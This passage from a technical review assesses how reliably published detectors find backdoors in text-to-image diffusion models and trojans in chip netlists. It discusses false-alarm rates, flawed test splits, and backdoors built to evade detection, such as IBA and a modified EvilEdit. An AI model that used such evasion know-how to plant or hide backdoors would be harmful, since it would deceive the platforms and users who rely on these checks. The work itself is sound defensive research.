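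Two other results suggest that small training sets can leave a detectable trace. *When LoRA Betrays* describes MasqLoRA as needing only a few training pairs, and TokenScanner flagged all 240 MasqLoRA files. In *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRAs on 19 to 50 pictures each, with the trigger in every caption, and could usually recover the subject with a search guided by the weights. Those LoRAs had one main subject and no separate backdoor, so the second result is only indirect evidence about backdoors.

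Separating the two effects would require holding the share constant while varying the number of different samples, which Liu and Zhang did not do. They also did not report whether each backdoor still worked at the shares where its trigger ranked poorly. The explanation for the trigger's high score assumes that the other words in the captions vary enough for their effects to stay small, but with only ten captions, some of those words may recur almost as often as the trigger and compete with it in the ranking.

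A few hundred poisoned pictures in a web-scale dataset would be the opposite case, with a larger count but a tiny share of the training data, so the signal would probably be much weaker. TokenScanner could not calculate the signal for a model trained from scratch on that dataset, because there would be no clean base model to subtract.

### Other traces in the weights

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *STEDiff* that planting a backdoor makes changes from training accumulate abnormally in the weights, and that only some denoising steps are important for planting it. Their detector, STEDF, combines features of the weights with differences between steps, and detected up to 99.8% of backdoors.

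The 99.8% is the best result, not an average, and it may not describe detection before use. Li, Liu and colleagues compared STEDF and other methods with NDDL in an input-level test, so the figure isn't directly comparable with TokenScanner's 96.55%.

### Searching by generating pictures

The closest approach to pure functional testing is to search for activation keys, the inputs that make a LoRA produce what it has learned. Liu and Zhang describe a 2025 method by Sharma, Tan and colleagues that searches for these keys by repeatedly generating images. The method is slow, and it is meant to discover a LoRA's hidden subject, which could be harmless, rather than to determine whether the LoRA has a backdoor.

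SCOPE, a later method by Qiu and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, generates pictures only at the end. It finds the main directions in which a LoRA responds to text, then looks for words and phrases that match them. It combines these into prompts and improves the prompts over 100 rounds by keeping the best, recombining them and making random changes. It repeats the whole search three times.

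The program then generates five pictures with the LoRA and five without it for each prompt on the shortlist. It discards prompts for which the LoRA's pictures are less similar to one another than the base model's are. Among the rest, it favors prompts whose LoRA pictures resemble those from the other prompts but differ from the base model's. The shortlist has at most 48 prompts, so this step generates at most 480 pictures, which takes about 16 minutes at two seconds each.

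The winning prompt can look like nonsense because it only has to make the LoRA show what it learned, not match the original trigger. For a LoRA trained on pictures of Brad Pitt, the prompt included invented words such as "bradldpitt".

Qiu and colleagues measured success by CLIP distance, where 0 is a perfect match and anything up to 0.3 counts as a match. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 LoRAs with readable triggers, SCOPE averaged 0.114, while the best other method without information about the subject averaged 0.383.

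| Version of SCOPE | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.114 |
| Search through the weights, without the picture comparison | 0.130 |
| Picture comparison, without the search through the weights | 0.393 |

Nearly all of the success came from using the weights. Without guidance, the last version found little by comparing pictures, but it did so for only a small sample of prompts, so the result doesn't rule out that a longer search would succeed.

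Codes with no obvious meaning made the search harder. Across Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, replacing a readable name with such a code raised the average distance from 0.129 to 0.252, still below the 0.3 limit. Qiu and colleagues also tested LoRAs whose training was meant to blur the trace in the weights. Among those that could still generate their subject, SCOPE failed to reveal it in only 4% of cases.

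These results may not carry over to backdoors. SCOPE looks for the one subject that dominates a LoRA, so it could easily find a file's legitimate main purpose and miss a small hidden one. Qiu and colleagues warn that a failed search is not evidence that a LoRA is harmless.

The search is simpler if the tester knows what to look for. *What Lurks Within?* (2025) presents PAIA, which checks whether a model has learned a particular subject, such as a celebrity or a cartoon character. It was more than 90% accurate on 320 specially trained models and 690 from a public site, and 18 to 40 times faster than earlier methods. A platform could use it to enforce a list of banned subjects, but it can't find a payload that isn't on the list.

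### Damage to prompts without a trigger

Some backdoors also affect prompts that don't contain the trigger, so a functional test might detect them without it. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied Rickrolling backdoors, which change the text encoder. In one, the trigger made pictures black and white. When a prompt without the trigger asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat, the model could produce a colour picture.

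Chen and Zhu's explanation is that the attacker trains the encoder to move triggered prompts towards the planted style while leaving clean prompts alone. The vectors for the style itself hardly move, but those for closely related prompts get distorted. They call this semantic drift and measure it for a prompt *x* as

drift(*x*) = 1 − cos(*f*<sub>clean</sub>(*x*), *f*<sub>backdoored</sub>(*x*)),

where *f*(*x*) is the encoder's vector for the prompt and cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

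For the black-and-white backdoor, the average drift was 9.4 times as large for 120 prompts that asked for black-and-white pictures as for 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". When the payload was blur, drift was 3.2 times as large for related prompts as for neutral ones, but it was only 1.5 times as large when the payload was a dog.

The pictures showed a similar pattern. The black-and-white backdoor worsened the match between prompt and picture significantly more for related prompts than for neutral ones (*p* < 0.001). The dog backdoor showed no significant difference (*p* = 0.83), although the worst-affected prompts about dogs lost slightly more accuracy than the worst-affected neutral ones. A Textual Inversion backdoor, which only adds a token, had little effect on clean prompts.

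Ordinary quality checks can miss this damage because few of their prompts mention the affected style. A tester could instead work through a list of styles. Testing 100 styles with 20 subjects each would take 2,000 pictures, or a little over an hour at two seconds per picture. This search is much smaller than one for a two-word trigger because the tester only has to ask for something close to the payload.

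A model's failure to produce a style would still be weak evidence of a backdoor, since fine-tuning without a backdoor can also make a model worse at some styles. Chen and Zhu compared their backdoored encoder with one they had fine-tuned on ordinary captions, but they tested the second encoder on general prompts, not on requests for black-and-white pictures. They also compared groups of prompts instead of building a detector, so they give no false positive rate for clean models. Their drift score requires the clean encoder, and a buyer who has that can compare the two files directly.

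## How far can the published detection rates be relied on?

Published detection rates are good evidence that a method can find the trojans or backdoors its developers tested it on, but much weaker evidence of how it would perform in use, where triggers are rarer, circuits and models are unfamiliar, and attackers may know the tests.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

BlackMirror caught 95.42% of triggered prompts and wrongly flagged 15.09% of clean ones. Li, Xu and colleagues measured these rates on test sets in which half the prompts contained a trigger. Suppose instead that one prompt in 10,000 does. Among a million prompts, 100 are triggered and 999,900 are clean, so BlackMirror would raise

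0.9542 × 100 ≈ 95 real alarms and 0.1509 × 999,900 ≈ 150,885 false ones.

Only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real. In general, if a share *π* of prompts is triggered, the share of alarms that are real is

*π* × TPR / (*π* × TPR + (1 − *π*) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The table uses BlackMirror's two rates throughout and changes only *π*, the base rate.

| Share of prompts with a trigger | Real alarms per million prompts | False alarms per million prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
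|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (as in the test) | 477,100 | 75,450 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,542 | 149,391 | 1 in 17 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 150,885 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 150,900 | 1 in 158,000 |

The figure of one in 10,000 is only an illustration. A backdoor triggered by "coffee" would activate more often, and one triggered by a secret code might never activate in ordinary use.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when triggered prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is triggered, a program that never flags anything is right about 99.99% of the time. NDDL, the most accurate of the detectors that read internal signals, classified 98.1% of prompts correctly on test sets that were half triggered. If its errors were split evenly between triggered and clean prompts, only about one in 200 of its alarms would be real at a base rate of one in 10,000.

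At that base rate, a detector as sensitive as BlackMirror would need a false positive rate of about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real. By the 3/*N* rule, a team would have to run about 31,000 clean prompts without a false alarm to demonstrate this with 95% confidence. Recent tests used 500 or 1,000 clean prompts per backdoor. Even with no false alarms, a test on 1,000 prompts could not rule out a false positive rate of 0.3%, at which only one alarm in 32 would be real.

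The harm done by false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. A service that withheld every flagged picture would refuse about 15% of honest requests. A platform that scanned LoRA files with TokenScanner would be better off, because it could check each flagged file with little computation. If one file in 1,000 had a backdoor, scanning 10,000 files would flag about 10 bad ones and 1,094 harmless ones. Generating 20 pictures for each flagged file would take about 12 hours on one graphics card, but a person or another model would still have to judge about 22,000 pictures.

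### When another team runs the detectors

In September 2026, Liu and Zhang compared several input-level detectors, including the version of TokenScanner that checks individual prompts. They tested the detectors on 15 backdoor settings, using 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts for each. The last column of the table applies the base rate of one in 10,000.

| Detector | AUC in its developers' tests | AUC here | True positive rate | False positive rate | Alarms per real one |
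|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenScanner, input-level | 0.99 (this test) | 0.99 | 95.91% | 3.65% | 380 |
| NaviT2I | 0.96 | 0.87 | 68.11% | 10.29% | 1,500 |
| SET | 0.95 | 0.80 | 52.21% | 8.44% | 1,600 |
| GrainPS | – | – | 36.85% | 11.09% | 3,000 |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, better version | 0.88 | 0.64 | 18.04% | 5.37% | 3,000 |

GrainPS is the detector from *Fine-grained Prompt Screening*. It gives only yes-or-no answers, so it has no AUC.

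Liu and Zhang developed the winning method, chose the backdoors and ran every detector themselves. Their method also needs a clean copy of the base model to calculate the weight changes, while NaviT2I, SET and Dynamic Attention Analysis need only the suspect model and some prompts. The comparison is therefore partly between testing with a golden reference and testing without one.

The thresholds also differ from those in the original papers. Liu and Zhang set every threshold with the same 1,000 clean prompts, mostly captions of ordinary photographs. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* had used triggered examples as well. Without them, the better version of its method caught none of the triggered prompts in one VillanDiffusion setting. Its AUC there was 0.74, meaning it still ranked triggered prompts above clean ones more often than not, so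 the failure came from where the threshold was set.

AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold can't explain a fall in AUC. For SET, much of the fall comes from backdoors that its developers hadn't tried. Its AUC was only 0.56 to 0.75 on the four LoRA settings. On IBA, which both teams tested, its AUC fell only from 0.93 in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* to 0.88. EvilEdit was an exception, because both teams tested it too but the AUC fell much further, from 0.83 to 0.64.

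The false positive rate can also change with the models tested. Liu and Zhang ran NaviT2I with one clean prompt on each of 840 harmless public LoRAs. It flagged 26% of them, compared with 10% of clean prompts in the main comparison.

### Five results for the same detector

Five teams have tested NaviT2I on EvilEdit. The table gives its accuracy when half the prompts contain a trigger. For the tests by Liu and Zhang and by Li, Xu and colleagues, this accuracy is calculated from the true and false positive rates.

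| Who ran the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues, who developed NaviT2I | 71.7% |
| *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* | 61.2% |
| Liu and Zhang | 61.3% |
| Li, Xu and colleagues | 72.0% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 94.8% |

The highest figure comes from the NDDL paper, which proposes a rival method, so bias towards one's own detector can't explain all the differences. UFID's results on Rickrolling vary even more, with an AUC of 0.98 in the Dynamic Attention Analysis paper and 0.37 in the SET paper. An AUC that far below 0.5 means UFID usually scored triggered prompts lower than clean ones.

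Some of the variation probably comes from how each team built its test set. The Dynamic Attention Analysis paper made each clean prompt by deleting the trigger from a triggered one, so the two groups had the same subjects. It also discarded triggered prompts unless two image-matching models both detected the payload. The SET paper tested EvilEdit with 500 triggered prompts about cats and 500 clean prompts chosen at random, so a detector could do well by responding to cats without recognising the trigger.

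It also helps to check a paper's summary against its tables. The text of the BlackMirror paper reports false positive rates below 5% when discussing the BadT2I and EvilEdit backdoors that replace objects, but its table lists 14% for BadT2I and 10% for EvilEdit.

### Backdoors designed with detectors in mind

*Trigger without Trace* (2025), which introduced IBA, a backdoor designed to evade detectors, reports that on average more than 98% of triggered samples got past three detection methods. The four researchers behind it also built T2IShield and Dynamic Attention Analysis, so they knew the defences well.

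The Dynamic Attention Analysis paper retested UFID and both versions of T2IShield on IBA. All three detectors had an F1 below 1 out of 100, yet the simpler version of T2IShield had an AUC of 0.94. The backdoor had left a measurable signal, but a threshold chosen for older backdoors missed it. A high bypass rate therefore doesn't always mean that the signal the detector relies on has disappeared.

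Newer detectors do better. In Liu and Zhang's comparison, the input-level version of TokenScanner caught all 500 of IBA's triggered prompts and SET caught 66%. But IBA predates both detectors, so these results don't show how either would perform against a backdoor designed to evade it.

Dynamic Attention Analysis tests its own detector against a version of EvilEdit modified to avoid it. The AUC of the better version of the detector fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, while the backdoor's success rate fell from 80% to 56%. This is encouraging, since avoiding the detector made the backdoor less reliable. But this was a single attempt by the detector's own developers, who had no strong reason to defeat it, and an outside team might find a more effective attack.

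### Testing on circuits the program has already seen

The test sets for hardware-trojan detectors have a different problem. Many Trust-Hub benchmarks are versions of the same circuit with different trojans added. If a detector is trained on one version and tested on another, nearly all the harmless gates in the test were also in its training data.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, measured how much this raises the scores. They used 16 netlists from five circuit families. Of the 49,124 gates in these netlists, 340 (0.69%) belonged to trojans. In the four families with more than one version, 46,626 of the 46,628 harmless gates had the same name as a gate in another version.

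The programs classified each gate from 36 features, such as its type, its number of connections and how rarely its output takes one of its values. Xiao and colleagues kept the features, settings and threshold the same and changed only which gates they held back for testing. In the simplest test, they pooled all the gates and held back a random tenth at a time. They also tried holding back one whole netlist, which left other versions of the circuit in the training data, and holding back a whole family. The table shows average results for random forest and XGBoost, two standard methods that combine many decision trees. F1 ranges from 0 to 1.

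| Held back for testing | Random forest, F1 | XGBoost, F1 | Random forest, trojan gates found | XGBoost, trojan gates found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random gates | 0.914 | 0.946 | 85.4% | 93.7% |
| One netlist | 0.636 | 0.732 | 57.4% | 72.8% |
| A whole family | 0.460 | 0.464 | 39.1% | 54.9% |

XGBoost's false positive rate also rose, from 0.11% when random gates were held back to 0.74% when a whole family was held back. In a netlist of 10,000 gates, 69 of them trojan gates, an engineer checking its alarms would find about 38 trojan gates instead of 65, and would have to check about 73 false alarms instead of 11.

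Choosing a different threshold would not fix this, because the ranking of the gates also got worse. Average precision, which measures how highly the trojan gates rank across all thresholds, fell from 0.978 to 0.577 for random forest. Logistic regression, a simpler method, had a low F1 on every split, between 0.23 and 0.29, but its average precision fell too.

The averages hide large differences between circuit families. When Xiao and colleagues held back the circuit s15850, the programs found 92% to 100% of its trojan gates, compared with 11% to 20% for the s38584 family. A paper that tested only one of these families could therefore report that a detector was excellent or nearly useless, depending on the family.

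Five families are too few to estimate the size of the effect on circuits in general. Both tree methods showed the fall in all five, but a standard sign test gives *p* = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five families. Some of the fall may also come from having fewer training examples, since holding back s38584 removes 92 of the 340 trojan gates and holding back random gates removes a tenth. Still, the order of the three splits stayed the same for the tree methods when the team changed the random seeds, removed cell types from the features or excluded netlists with errors.

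The random split suits a company checking new versions of a circuit it already knows. The results for held-back families are more relevant to a buyer with an unfamiliar circuit.

### Finding known trojans in hidden netlists

A contest at the 2025 ICCAD chip-design conference avoided some of these problems by testing programs on 60 netlists that the organisers had withheld. Forty contained one of ten known types of trojan and 20 were clean. The programs had to decide whether each netlist contained a trojan and, if so, identify its gates (localisation).

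*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes LoRD, a set of hand-written rules that search a netlist for the structure each type of trojan leaves. On the 40 netlists with trojans, LoRD detected every trojan and identified their gates with an average F1 of 0.957, compared with an average of 0.886 for the contest's top five teams. Nader Tehrani and colleagues also built a language-model classifier for comparison, which scored only 0.254 even though they told it which group of trojans to look for. It found 83% of the trojan gates, but on average only 20% of the gates it flagged belonged to a trojan.

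The programs differed more on the clean netlists. LoRD classified 19 of 20 correctly (95%), while the top five teams' accuracy was 70%. A program that flags 30% of clean designs would create a lot of unnecessary work at a company where trojans are rare. LoRD's false positive rate is uncertain, because one error in 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

LoRD's high scores apply to the ten trojan types that Nader Tehrani and colleagues wrote rules for. They had the hardware code for each type, and all the netlists used the contest's set of gates. The organisers had also disclosed which hidden netlists contained trojans, although the team says it set the rules' thresholds on the public netlists and left them unchanged. The contest is good evidence that a program can recognise a known trojan after synthesis has rearranged its gates, but it did not test whether any program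 could find a type outside those ten.

Both studies therefore give more reason to doubt high scores from learned netlist detectors when details of the test are missing. Nader Tehrani and colleagues add that the high accuracies reported for some language-model detectors may come from restricted validation, a point they take from Krieg's critique of Trust-Hub.

### Trigger coverage and an attacker who knows the tests

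Trigger coverage has a similar weakness as a measure of security. It equals the chance of catching an attacker who picks a trigger at random from the same pool the researchers used, but an attacker who knows the test set can choose a trigger it doesn't cover. Against this attacker, 99% coverage may offer no more protection than 50%.

Keeping the test vectors secret and generating new ones for each batch of chips helps, but how much it helps depends on whether different test sets miss the same triggers, which coverage doesn't measure. Suppose the published coverage is 95%, meaning that each new test set activates 95% of the sampled triggers on average. If every trigger has the same 95% chance of being activated each time, independently, two test sets together miss a given trigger only 0.25% of the time. But if every test set misses the same 5% of triggers, a hundred test sets activate no more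 triggers than one.

The number that matters against a well-informed attacker is

min over *t* of P(a new test set activates *t*),

where *t* ranges over all the triggers that could occur. Researchers can't calculate this for a large circuit, but they could generate several test sets for the same sample of triggers and report how often each trigger is missed. There is some reason to expect stubborn cases, such as the last few triggers that TARMAC failed to activate within 120 hours in the tests by Meng and colleagues.

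### What shared benchmarks make possible

Public benchmarks are still worth having despite these problems. Xiao and colleagues could test the effect of circuit families because anyone can download the Trust-Hub netlists. They also found in the files a misspelled trojan label, two inputs with no source and a netlist too ambiguous to use, errors that would have stayed hidden in a private collection. Eight of the ten trojan types in the contest also came from Trust-Hub.

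Image-model researchers also rely on shared material. Li, Xu and colleagues followed the BackdoorDM framework in their tests, and Liu and Zhang used backdoored models released by other teams or trained their own with the released code. Without that material, each team could test only its own backdoors, and nobody could have found that NaviT2I's accuracy on one backdoor ranges from 61% to 95%.

Most of the missing information would cost little to publish. Xiao and colleagues recommend giving the results for random and family splits side by side, along with the score for each family and a record of which gates were in which test. For chips and image models together, a convincing evaluation would report:

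- the true and false positive rates at a threshold fixed beforehand, the number of clean items tested, and the share of alarms that would be real at several base rates
- whether the developers used any triggered prompts or known trojans to set the threshold
- false alarms on the kinds of clean product that buyers actually have, such as popular LoRAs or netlists with test circuitry
- separate results for each backdoor or circuit family, including families left out of training entirely
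- how the test counts triggers that fail to produce the payload
- for logic tests, the size and rarity of the sampled triggers, whether the tester could use scan chains, and which triggers repeated test sets kept missing
- a test against trojans or backdoors that another team designed with full knowledge of the detector
- the score for every item, so that others can try a different threshold or base rate without running the whole experiment again
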